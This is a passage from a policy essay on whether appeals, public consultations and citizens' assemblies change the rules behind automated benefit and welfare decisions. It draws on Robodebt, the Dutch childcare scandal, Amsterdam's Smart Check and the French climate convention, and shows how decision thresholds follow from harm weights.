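Outsiders are also better at blocking an objective than at choosing a new one. The Dutch judges could rule that SyRI was unlawful, but it was not their role to decide how much fraud the country should tolerate in exchange for privacy. If a court struck down Carol's threshold, the office would have to set another, and its head of debt recovery would still have a target to meet.

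## Do successful appeals change the rule behind the decision?

If Carol Hayes wins her appeal, her colleague whose wages also came late still gets nothing. Defenders of appeals expect the office to fix such problems on its own. Every lost case costs it money and takes up staff time, and after enough losses somebody senior should ask why the agent keeps getting late wages wrong. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), an Australian study, quotes a former chief justice, Gerard Brennan, as saying that tribunals are also meant to improve officials' original decisions.

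Critics think an office would rather settle individual cases than change the rule. Suppose the office wrongly refuses 1,000 payments of £1,000 each and loses 80 appeals. It pays the winners £80,000 and keeps £920,000. If its ministry judges it on money recovered, it has little reason to look for the other 920 people.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was meant to recover overpaid benefits, began as a pilot in 2015 and moved to an online platform in September 2016. Entitlements depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for a longer period. The software spread that total evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as the person's real fortnightly income.

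Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. If her employer had recorded the wages against the whole year, the software would calculate her income as A$500 every fortnight. She would then have to explain A$6,500 that she appeared not to have reported. If she couldn't, the department would raise a debt against her and add a 10 per cent "recovery fee".

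Officials had warnings before the launch. In 2014, a government lawyer advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the law. An internal analysis the same year found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which held its first-tier hearings in private and did not publish the decisions. In March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney, a law professor, asked the department to address the legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department sent a written submission that did not consider whether averaging was lawful, and did not attend. Carney ruled that an average could not prove a debt and told the department to recalculate from fortnightly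 pay records.

The department concluded that it had no grounds to challenge the ruling. A challenge would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, which usually published its decisions. In May 2018, an official advised against contesting another loss because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena", according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a 2024 speech by Kyrou, the judge who then led the tribunal.

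A Royal Commission later counted 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for averaging, and about 114 that accepted it. The department was losing roughly four out of five of these cases. It didn't tell tribunal members about the earlier rulings, and it used the disagreement among members as a reason to continue. The New Daily (2023) reported that the manager of the department's appeals branch told the commission she had not read a key ruling, and that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions made each year (about 33 per person).

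The courts were harder to ignore. Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019. The government's lawyers privately advised that she had a good chance of winning, but the department wiped her debt before the hearing, which ended the case. Deanna Amato sued in June. The department wiped her debt too but refused to pay interest on money it had already taken, so her case continued, as Carney explains in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023).

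The litigation also led the department to ask the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, whether averaging was lawful. He delivered his opinion in September 2019. On 19 November, 32 months after Carney's ruling, the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts solely on averaged income.

By then the department had raised about 794,000 unlawful debts against some 526,000 people. Carney puts the share that reached the tribunal at five in 10,000. The Royal Commission's count of rulings on averaging is slightly higher, at about seven for every 10,000 debts.

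The goal behind the rule outlasted it. The Royal Commission traced the scheme to a drive for budget savings. The head of the department said that when she proposed an apology in November 2019, the minister replied that he would "find other means or other sources of data" to identify debts.

Ordinary neglect can keep agencies from learning from successful appeals, much as concealment did in Robodebt. Robodebt was arguably exceptional because officials concealed so much. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* found that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2024 study examined documents from four large agencies and interviewed their staff. Most of the agencies had no agency-wide way of using tribunal outcomes to improve their decisions. They learned least from cases they had settled,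 even though an agency has often realised that it would lose by the time it settles.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

In Australia, the rule stayed in place even though claimants usually won their appeals. Parents in the Netherlands mostly lost, and each loss made the next case harder to win.

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a benefit that covered part of their childcare costs, and parents had to pay the rest. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, the authority often demanded the entire year's benefit back. A parent who received €10,000 and was €500 short on her share could owe the full €10,000. Officials also pursued whole groups of families on suspicion of fraud. In 2014, for example, they stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven.

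Parents appealed, and for years the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, held that the law left the authority no choice. Some lower courts tried to soften the rule, but the Council of State overturned their rulings. Lawyers could then accurately tell new clients that they were likely to lose.

On 23 October 2019, the Council of State changed its interpretation of the statute. It held that a parent who had paid part of the costs was entitled to a corresponding part of the benefit, and that the authority had to consider whether full repayment was proportionate. Parliament had not changed the relevant law, so the court could presumably have reached this result years earlier. In 2021, the court acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

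It is hard to tell how much the appeals contributed to the change. The court changed the rule when deciding them, and the change applied to everyone at once, which 431 Australian rulings had failed to achieve. But the national ombudsman had criticised the authority in 2017, and by 2019 journalists and two persistent members of parliament had made the families' treatment a national issue. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed the courts as well as ministers and officials, and the government resigned a month later.

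Parents who appealed against a repayment were also not challenging the risk model that the authority used to select applications for checks. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Verboeket and van den Brink (2026), in *Netherlands*, explain that Dutch administrative courts can examine a regulation or policy only indirectly, through the individual decision under appeal. Using an algorithm does not count as a decision, so anyone who wants to contest its use has to go to the civil courts.

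Defenders of appeals have a better example in Britain, one that closely resembles Carol's case. Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, counts wages in the monthly period when they arrive. When payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday, some employers paid early, so two months' wages were counted in one period and the benefit dropped sharply. Four single mothers challenged this, and in June 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the government's refusal to fix the problem was irrational. By November, the government had changed the regulations to let officials count one of the payments in another month.

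So a win can change a rule quickly, at least when the problem is narrow and the fix is fairly cheap. But the women had specialist lawyers and won through judicial review, in which a court examines whether the government acted lawfully. An ordinary appeal about one month's payment would have been much less likely to change the regulations.

### How many people appeal, and who they are

The most detailed recent figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older and disabled Americans at public expense. In 2024, these plans fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests for prior authorisation, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and the plans fully or partly reversed their decisions in 80.7 per cent of those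 appeals.

Multiplying the two rates shows that appeals reversed about 9 per cent of all refusals, or roughly 380,000. The other 3.7 million stood, though many may have been correct.

The pattern is similar for Personal Independence Payment, a British benefit that helps with the extra costs of a disability. In recent years, tribunals have sided with claimants in roughly two thirds of hearings, but claimants appeal fewer than one in ten initial decisions. The government can also revise a decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing, which ends the appeal without a ruling.

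A high success rate says little about how many mistakes remain. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 1,000 people:

| What happens | Appeals | Refusals corrected | Wrong refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% appeal and 80% of them win | 100 | 80 | 920 |
| 10% appeal and all of them win | 100 | 100 | 900 |
| 20% appeal and 80% of them win | 200 | 160 | 840 |
| 10% appeal, 80% win, and the office then corrects half of the remaining cases because they share the same fault | 100 | 540 | 460 |

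Perfect tribunals would help only 20 more people, and doubling the number of appeals would help 80 more. Applying the lessons of the first 80 wins to similar cases would help 460.

Some evidence suggests that Medicare Advantage plans don't learn much from the appeals they lose. They reversed more than 80 per cent of appealed refusals in every year from 2019 to 2024, and they refused a slightly larger share of requests in 2024 than in 2022. If they had corrected the causes of those reversals, the reversal rate would probably have fallen. Another explanation, from KFF, is that doctors may leave out documents at first and supply them on appeal. In that case, the original refusal may have followed the rules, and a plan would do better to ask for the missing documents than to change its criteria.

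The 2025 figures look better than the 2024 figures, but the two can't be compared directly. LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers, notes that the 2025 figures come from a new set of public reports by 14 companies. That year, insurers reversed about 67 per cent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in Medicaid plans and 43 per cent in plans from the federal insurance marketplace, according to MedCity News (2026).

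The 80 per cent success rate may not apply to people who never appealed, because people are more likely to appeal if they have good evidence, a lot at stake, or a doctor or adviser who will do the paperwork. At the rates above, 885 of every 1,000 refusals go unchallenged. If those were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 714 would be mistakes, but if only 20 per cent were wrong, 177 would be. The appeals data don't show which number is closer to the truth.

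Who appeals also affects what an office learns. A claimant who is too ill to read the letter, or who works nights and misses the deadline, may have a stronger case than many people who do appeal. If appeals are the office's only source of feedback, it will mostly find the mistakes it makes in the cases of people who are better able to appeal.

Appeal rates also vary widely between insurers. Kaiser's members appealed against 1.6 per cent of refusals, and CVS's against 19.9 per cent. Kaiser runs its own hospitals, so its doctors may resolve many disagreements before anybody files an appeal. A low appeal rate can mean that an organisation makes few mistakes, that it fixes them informally, or that people have given up.

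A better way to measure mistakes is to have an independent reviewer check a random sample of all refusals, including those sent to people who never opened the letter. If 20 per cent of refusals were wrong, a sample of 400 would usually give an estimate within about four percentage points of the true rate.

### Carrying one win to the rule

In October 2024, Australia replaced the tribunal that reviews federal government decisions, partly because of Robodebt. The new tribunal must publish any decision that involves a significant conclusion of law or has significant implications for government policy. Its president must tell ministers about systemic problems found in its cases, and can send an important case to a senior panel. Other tribunal members must normally take the panel's decision into account in similar cases, though it doesn't bind them as a court's ruling would. The tribunal can also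 compel an agency to attend.

Kyrou believes these powers would have exposed Robodebt by about March 2017. He concedes that an agency could still avoid a ruling by settling on terms that favour the claimant. The president could then refer the problem to a separate council, whose reports go to parliament. A test-case programme is another partial answer. The Australian tax office has long run one that can pay a taxpayer's legal costs when a case would clarify the law.

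Publishing a ruling doesn't force an agency to accept its reasoning. For decades, Australia's benefits agency had used a different method, income apportionment, which spread a person's wages across more than one payment period even if she had not earned them in all the periods. In August 2024, the old tribunal published a ruling that cast doubt on how the government was recalculating the resulting debts. The department announced that it would follow its own reading of the law instead.

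In June 2026, the High Court unanimously accepted the department's interpretation, according to a statement from the Department of Social Services (2026). Tribunals make mistakes, so an agency shouldn't have to accept every ruling as final. But if it disagrees with a ruling, it should have to appeal so that a court can decide who is right.

In 2025, Parliament had already retrospectively validated debts that the agency had calculated by apportionment, a method that Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026) describes as unlawful. Up to three million people had such debts, worth as much as A$4.4 billion in total. Even a fully successful challenge to a rule may not last if the legislature is willing to change the law behind it.

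*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends stable public change logs, and remedies that "fix both outcomes and rules". In the benefit office's log, each entry could give the ground on which an appeal succeeded, how many other people it might affect, and what the office changed. If the office changed nothing, the office would have to explain why.

A 2024 federal rule requires American insurers to publish how often they refuse requests and how often appeals succeed, but not whether a reversal led them to change anything. A closer precedent comes from coroners in England and Wales, who must report any risk of further deaths they see to an organisation that could reduce it. The organisation has 56 days to explain what it will do, or why it will do nothing, and the reports and replies are usually public. Benefit appeals don't seem to have an equivalent, so a full log of reversals and the changes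 that followed is largely untested there.

The office could be required to review a rule after a set number of people, say 20, win on the same ground. The 431 adverse Robodebt rulings averaged about 60 a year, a pace that would have triggered a review within four months.

A fixed number works less well for rarer problems. Suppose Carol's office wrongly suspends 300 people a quarter, 10 per cent of them appeal and 80 per cent of the appeals succeed. That makes 24 successful appeals a quarter. If late wages account for one in ten of those, the office would take about two years to reach 20 on that ground. The number should be lower for rare grounds, or depend on the share of appeals that succeed. Settlements also have to count, because otherwise the office could keep the total at 19 by paying the twentieth person before her hearing.

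This design appears untested for benefit decisions. Australia's duty to report systemic problems is similar, but it relies on the president's judgement rather than a set number.

**Automatic reopening of like cases.** Governments have reopened similar cases after particular defeats. In November 2016, a British tribunal ruled that people who struggle to travel because of psychological distress could qualify for more Personal Independence Payment. The government rewrote the regulations to reverse the ruling's effect, but in December 2017 the High Court found the new version discriminatory. Ministers then accepted the decision and promised to check about 1.6 million existing claims without requiring claimants to apply. They expected up to 220,000 people to gain. But British law generally limits back payments after such a ruling to the period since the ruling, so people still lost money from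 earlier years.

In Australia, by contrast, people affected by income apportionment must apply for compensation, which is up to A$600 for each eligible debt. Victoria Legal Aid has urged the government to contact everyone affected. Otherwise, the scheme will probably favour the sort of people who appeal.

A standing duty to reopen similar cases would go further than either example, and it seems to be untested. The work involved would depend on how easily an office could find the cases. If Carol's office kept proper records, it could search for everyone the agent suspended after two months' wages arrived together. It would be harder to find everyone whose letter the agent had summarised badly.

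**Group claims.** A class action over Robodebt began on the day the minister announced the end of averaging. In 2020, the government settled it and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. People who had never appealed also got their money back. In the Netherlands, group claims go to the civil courts, which can also examine the use of a system itself, as the court in The Hague did when it ruled against SyRI.

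Group claims also make it more expensive for an office to keep a rule and settle individual cases. The New Daily (2025) reported that Robodebt had recovered at least A$751 million from benefit recipients. The government had to return that money, and it agreed to pay A$112 million in the first settlement and A$475 million more in a second in 2025. Dropping the rule after Carney's decision in 2017 would have cost far less, but the officials who chose to keep it did not have to pay these costs themselves.

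## Do governments act on what the public recommends?

Carol Hayes's tenants' group could try to change the benefit office's rule before anyone has to appeal, by taking its case to a public consultation or a citizens' assembly. Supporters of public deliberation expect good advice to influence the office's decision, because it would be awkward to pay for experts and facilitators and then ignore a reasoned report from ordinary residents. Sceptics expect the office to adopt only the recommendations it already liked, which researchers call cherry-picking.

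### What happened to 611 Spanish proposals

The most systematic evidence comes from Spain. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017) tracked proposals from 39 local processes held between 2007 and 2011 in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid. The processes were participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend part of a town's money, strategic plans, advisory councils and one-off consultations. The researchers took up to 20 proposals from each process, 611 in all, and in 2014 used documents and 162 interviews to find out what the town had done with them. A proposal that officials accepted but then did nothing about counted as a failure.

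Towns had carried out 36 per cent of the 555 proposals with reliable information in full and about 32 per cent in part or in a changed form, and had rejected or dropped the other 32 per cent. Three of the 39 processes had no proposal carried out in full, and four had all of them carried out.

But the towns did not choose at random. Font and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how each feature of a proposal affected its chance of being carried out in full, with the other features held constant:

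| Feature | Chance if yes | Chance if no |
|---|---|---|
| Governing politicians and the responsible civil servants both strongly support it | 46% | 17% |
| It challenges the town's existing policy or practice | 26% | 42% |
| It costs little (compared with a high cost) | 49% | 24% |
| Someone outside the town will help pay for it | 49% | 31% |
| It comes from a participatory budget | 51% | 30% |
| The process had facilitators, outside consultants and good information (compared with none of these) | 45% | 24% |

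The last row supports the advocates of deliberation, although a town that pays for a good process may be more willing to listen. The first row, which shows the largest difference in the table, supports the sceptics. Font and colleagues conclude that towns would probably have carried out many of the successful proposals even if no resident had asked.

The 17 per cent figure is the study's closest measure of leverage, though a rough one. It includes proposals that either the politicians or the civil servants strongly supported, so the figure for proposals that nobody in government wanted may be lower. But some officials may have come to support a proposal because residents argued for it well.

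The overall success rate may also be too high, because the study missed badly run processes that left no records and relied partly on officials' own accounts. Many of the proposals were small, such as a walking trail from a castle. Asking a benefit office to raise its threshold from 70 to 85 is a harder request, because it challenges existing practice and would reduce the money the office recovers.

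### How many of the 149 French proposals became policy?

In France's Citizens' Convention for the Climate, 150 people chosen by lot worked from October 2019 to June 2020 on how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions to 40 per cent below their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". They made 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised that their proposals would go "without filters" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. He rejected three and committed to the other 146, according to the International Energy Agency's summary, *Citizen's Climate Convention in France*.

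People who later counted the results disagreed. Carbone 4, a climate consultancy, found that the government had included 18 proposals as they stood and left out 26, with the rest adopted only partially. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, reached a more favourable result:

| Count | In full | In part or modified | The rest |
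|---|---|---|---|
| Macron's commitment | 98% | – | 2% |
| Carbone 4 | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | 20% | 51% | 29% |

According to one consultancy's figures, the government adopted 12 per cent of the convention's proposals and acted on 83 per cent, so people can cite the same source to call the convention a failure or a success.

The results differ partly because of timing. Carbone 4 counted as the climate law was nearing the end of its passage through parliament, while the other study came out years later, after the government had had time to put more into practice. But timing alone can't explain why the later study also has more proposals in the last column. The two teams probably used different criteria to separate modified proposals from abandoned ones.

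It can be hard to tell partial adoption from refusal. The citizens wanted every employee to have access to an allowance for cycling or sharing a car to work. Parliament raised the maximum from €400 to €500 a year but did not extend it to everyone, and fewer than 1 per cent of employees were receiving it, according to Réseau Action Climat (2020), a network of French environmental groups. One could fairly call this partial adoption or say that the government refused the main request.

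Counting accepted recommendations also gives each one equal weight. Suppose the tenants' group makes ten recommendations to Carol's office. Nine are about clearer letters and longer opening hours, and the tenth is to treat a wrongly stopped claim as the worse error. If the office accepts only the first nine, its uptake is 90 per cent, but its agent's objective hasn't changed.

### Why adoption does not prove influence

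Even a perfect count would not show what a government would have done without the public's advice. The French convention asked the government to end domestic flights wherever the train takes under four hours. Macron agreed only to close some routes where the train takes under two and a half hours, and Réseau Action Climat points out that this step had already been announced before the convention. A count could list this as partial adoption, although the citizens had apparently changed nothing.

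To measure the public's influence, a researcher has to subtract what the authority would have done anyway. If Carol's office adopts six of ten recommendations but had already planned five of them, the public influenced one. If the office adopts only a higher threshold that it had resisted for years, the public had much more influence, even though the office adopted fewer recommendations.

Nobody can observe what a government would have planned without the convention, but researchers can look for published plans, earlier budget lines and statements by ministers. Averchenkova and colleagues found that several of the convention's recommendations had not been part of the established political debate before it met. This is fairly good evidence of influence, since the government was probably not about to adopt ideas that hardly anyone was discussing.

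The study also found that the government preferred recommendations based on incentives to those based on regulation, and responded more to detailed ones. The preference for incentives looks like cherry-picking. The response to detail is more encouraging for a tenants' group. It can't change a ministry's preferences, but it can write "count wages in the month people earned them" instead of "treat claimants fairly".

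### Three governments ask about AI

Most governments that want advice on AI publish a document and invite comments rather than hold a convention. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three such consultations: Australia's on responsible AI, Colombia's on a national plan for adopting AI, and an American one on models whose weights anyone can download. They classified the commenters, then looked in official documents and speeches for evidence that the comments had made a difference.

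| | Australia (2023) | Colombia (2024) | United States (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to comment | About nine weeks | About nine days | About five weeks |
| Submissions | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of those published) | Academia (58%) | Individuals (74%) |
| Result | Interim response that cited particular submissions | Final plan six days after comments closed | Report that did not show how comments had influenced it |

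Colombia's ministry told the researchers that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments and included relevant ones. But the final plan kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes. Six days is very little time to rethink a national plan, so the ministry had probably settled the main points before it asked for comments.

The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and many people answered only a few. A senior official later said the agency had "listened to concerns" but did not say which ones.

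Aaronson and Moreno placed the three governments on a scale of participation that runs from informing people to empowering them, where the authority promises "We will implement what you decide". They found that all three had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but they called none "responsive". That seems harsh on Australia, which also held roundtables and an online town hall. In its response, the Australian government linked public concerns to measures such as a temporary expert group on AI guardrails, which operated until September 2024. It also answered suggestions from an anonymous individual and the software company Salesforce.

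The people who commented were few and unrepresentative, so the study can't show that the governments were wrong to leave their policies unchanged. Australia received roughly one submission for every 50,000 residents. But a government that doesn't report what it did with comments gives people little reason to send any. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that only 32 per cent of people in member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions from a public consultation.

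### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Unlike those consultations, Amsterdam's consultation on Smart Check concerned a particular system that decides about people. The city asked benefit recipients about it while the design could still change. Smart Check was a scoring model, so it had less freedom than an agent, but it is the closest real case to Carol's.

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to screen applications for welfare. The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about an applicant, such as her assets and past benefits. If the score was above 0.56, an investigator would look at the application and could demand bank statements or visit her home. More than half of the city's investigations of applicants were finding no wrongdoing. Officials hoped the model would investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s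 High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by three news organisations.

In autumn 2021, officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. Its members distrusted the plan from the start. After their comments, the city reduced the number of variables, removing some that could introduce bias, including age. The council still wasn't persuaded, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It added that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued the experiment.

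Two months later, the city found in tests that its first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also tested its caseworkers, which few authorities do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The developers then changed how much weight the training data gave to different groups, and most of the model's bias by nationality disappeared.

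Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the model's bias depended on how it was measured. The city wanted the model to wrongly flag the same share of all applicants in each group. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch ones. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33.3 per cent of the non-Dutch and 39.6 per cent of the Dutch, so by that measure it treated Dutch applicants worse. The city chose the first measure because a needless investigation harms the person investigated. This choice of objective is defensible, but it is unclear whether the Participation Council had any say in it.

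Amsterdam's city councillors learned about Smart Check in March 2023, after officials had been working on it for years. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it to vote. In its register entry, the city promised to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents.

The model then screened nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Bias also returned, but in the opposite direction. The model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher threshold could have stopped the model from flagging too many people, but would not have removed the new bias.

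The project team wanted about another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. He later said that he would have found such a biased algorithm very difficult to justify, and that other parties "would have rightly criticized me about that".

### Which objection had leverage?

The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, instead describes the pilot's results as positive on the chosen measures and attributes the project's end to the city council, whose concerns reflected those of the Participation Council. The claim of positive results is hard to reconcile with the figures the city gave to journalists. The claim about the city council's role is more plausible, since Groot Wassink answered to the councillors and mentioned their likely criticism.

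The Participation Council's letter wasn't enough to stop Smart Check, although the council did change which variables the model used. The city continued the project for more than a year after the letter, and its project manager said the apparently fair test results allowed the work to go on. If the pilot had gone well, he would almost certainly have wanted to keep the model.

If the pilot had gone just as badly but no politician had been watching, the team would probably have got its extra year. The bias results gave Groot Wassink a reason to stop, and he also had an incentive because he faced having to defend them in public. The national childcare-benefits scandal, which had brought down a government less than three years earlier, must have made that prospect worse.

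The benefit recipients had the most influence over the model's variables, less over its use, and the least over its objective. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living and its own distrust of claimants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. This would have used much the same technology for a different objective. Instead, the city went back to its caseworkers. It knew their decisions were biased, and they still look for applications to investigate.

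### Ways to tie the authority's hands

Giraudet (2022), who led a group of researchers observing the French convention, called for a stronger "commitment structure" to settle in advance how an authority must follow up on an assembly's proposals. Several such structures exist. Each would have changed what Amsterdam had to do after the letter of March 2022:

| Commitment | What the city would have had to do | How it could still have started the pilot |
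|---|---|---|
| Duty to reply with reasons | Answer each objection in public | Give its reasons and continue |
| Permanent citizens' council | Answer to a lasting body that could return to the subject | Refuse its advice each time |
| Vote of the elected council | Win a recorded vote | Persuade a majority of councillors |
| Referendum | Win a citywide vote | Persuade a majority of voters |
| Veto for recipients | Get the Participation Council's consent | Change the plan until the council agreed |

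**A duty to reply** is the least demanding option. It forces officials to give a reason that others can challenge, but it needs a deadline and someone to enforce it. In May 2021, the French legislator Paula Forteza asked the environment minister a citizen's question about the "without filters" promise. Parliament withdrew the question more than a year later because its term had ended (Forteza, 2021, *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC*).

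A permanent citizens' council makes it harder for an authority to wait until people forget what an assembly recommended. In 2019 the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking Community, home to fewer than 80,000 people, created a council of 24 residents chosen by lot. They serve for 18 months, choose topics for separate citizens' assemblies, and monitor what happens to those assemblies' recommendations. Politicians must discuss the recommendations in public with the assembly and explain why they reject any.

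The council's power to choose its own topics may matter as much as the duty to explain. vTaiwan declined partly because the government could keep important subjects from reaching it. A permanent council in Amsterdam could have put welfare checks on the agenda itself. But the Belgian parliament can still reject everything the council recommends, and politicians are easier to hold to account in a small region where residents may know them personally.

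**A vote in parliament** makes named politicians take responsibility. Macron's promise seemed to offer this, but members of parliament voted on a climate bill the government had written itself. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*, calls the episode a cautionary tale of a state making a promise it can't keep. A president can promise to submit a text unchanged but can't guarantee that parliament will pass it. A more realistic rule would require a recorded vote on the citizens' own wording before any vote on an amended version. For Carol's office, councillors would have to vote openly on whether a wrongly stopped claim should count as the worse error.

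A referendum can give a recommendation the force of law. Ireland's Constitutional Convention, made up of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair, supported same-sex marriage, and 62 per cent of voters approved it in 2015. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a chair preceded the 2018 abortion referendum, which passed with 66 per cent of the vote. These are probably the most famous successes of citizens' assemblies.

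But Ireland can't amend its constitution without a referendum, so the assemblies did not give the public that power. Politicians also choose which recommendations reach the ballot and how to word them. In 2024 the government put forward weaker wording on care than an assembly had recommended, and 74 per cent of voters rejected it. A referendum would also serve Amsterdam's welfare recipients poorly, because there were only about 35,000 of them in a city of more than 900,000, and most voters would never have had a welfare application scored.

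**A veto before deployment** is the only one of these that lets the people a system affects make the final decision. Amsterdam's welfare clients have no veto, because their council can advise the city's executive uninvited but is only an advisory committee (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). Employees in Germany have more power. Their elected works council must agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides can't agree.

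A veto in March 2022 would have spared applicants the pilot and saved part of the roughly €500,000 that the city spent on Smart Check. But the city might then never have compared its model with its caseworkers and discovered that the caseworkers were biased too. A veto should therefore stop officials from using a system on new applications but let them test it on old ones, without consequences for anyone.

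### Should anyone be able to bind an elected government?

Lafont objects that voters can't remove an assembly's members, and the same is true of a committee of benefit recipients. An assembly can also recommend generous spending without having to raise the money. If either body can overrule Amsterdam's elected council, voters who want stricter checks can't get them even by winning elections. This is a serious objection to giving either body a permanent veto.

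This objection is much weaker against the other commitments, because they leave the decision with elected politicians or voters. In Amsterdam, a binding procedure could hardly have overruled the elected council, which had never voted on Smart Check; officials had chosen the variables, the fairness measure and the threshold. A compulsory vote would have given the councillors more power, as the American surveillance ordinances do.

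Elected governments also regularly bind themselves by signing treaties, creating independent regulators and passing laws that courts enforce against them. A later parliament can usually repeal such a law, but it has to do so openly. A government could give citizens' recommendations the same protection, so that a minister who wanted to abandon them would have to change the law instead of quietly ignoring them.

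For a system that can stop someone's rent money, a suspensive veto seems a reasonable compromise. If the recipients' committee objected, deployment would stop until the elected council heard the committee and overrode it in a recorded vote, with written reasons. This would prevent officials from simply noting the objection and proceeding, without letting recipients block every check forever. The councillors might still have approved Smart Check in 2022, when the reweighted model looked fair, but they would have known about it a year earlier and had to explain why they rejected the objections of the people it would score.

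## Can an objective chosen by the public be put into an agent and kept there?

Suppose the elected council sides with Carol Hayes's tenants' group and votes that wrongly stopping an honest person's rent money is worse than missing a fraud. Even if the benefit office accepts the vote, someone there still has to turn it into a setting for the agent. A supplier or a new head of debt recovery could later undo that setting without asking anyone.

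### A number people can argue about

The calculation that gave a threshold of one in six for the office's five-to-one weights works for any weights. Let *w* be the harm of wrongly suspending an honest claimant, *m* the harm of missing a fraud, and *p* the probability that a particular claimant is committing one. Suspending her does less expected harm than leaving her alone when

*p* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *w*

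Collecting the terms with *p* on one side gives *p* × (*w* + *m*) > *w*, so the office should suspend her only when

*p* > *w* / (*w* + *m*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so nobody has to assign a monetary value to an eviction. The threshold is 0.5 if the harms are equal and 0.9 if a wrongful suspension is nine times as bad as a missed fraud.

Now take 100 claims that the agent scores at 0.6, and assume the score is accurate, so that 60 are fraudulent and 40 are honest:

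| Weights | Threshold | What the office does | Honest people suspended | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = *m* | 0.5 | Suspends all 100 | 40 | 0 |
| *w* = 9 × *m* | 0.9 | Suspends nobody | 0 | 60 |

Each result is correct given its own weights. If a missed fraud counts as one unit of harm, suspending everyone does 40 units under the first row's weights and 360 under the second's. Suspending nobody does 60 under either. Engineers can improve the estimate of *p*, but they know no more than anyone else about how bad it is to lose one's rent money.

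An assembly could discuss this without algebra by asking how many frauds the office would have to catch to justify suspending one honest person. At a threshold *t*, the answer for the most borderline cases is *t* / (1 − *t*), which is one at 0.5 and nine at 0.9. Members could also apply this formula to a threshold that officials have already chosen. Amsterdam's Smart Check flagged welfare applications that scored above 0.56. If that score was a true probability, the city was treating a needless investigation as about 1.3 times as bad as a missed error.

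A single pair of weights is crude because it ignores that a suspension hurts a parent in arrears more than someone with savings. People can also disagree about what the weights should be. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) note in *WeBuildAI* that even people who fully agree on high-level moral principles tend to disagree about the thresholds and trade-offs that an algorithm needs.

### Ten years of arguing about kidneys

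The United States has had a long public argument of this kind about how to allocate donated kidneys. A national algorithm matches about 15,000 kidneys from deceased donors each year with a waiting list of more than 100,000 people, according to the researcher David Robinson, who told the story in his book *Voices in the Code* (2022) and in a talk at the research institute Data & Society. Patients, surgeons, data scientists, public officials and advocates worked on new rules between 2004 and 2014, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's page on the book.

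The old rules often gave a young donor's kidney to an elderly patient and an old donor's kidney to a young one, who would probably need a second transplant. The first proposal was to maximise the total years of life gained. A separate organisation simulated this proposal and found that the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would triple, while the share going to people over 50 would fall by about half.

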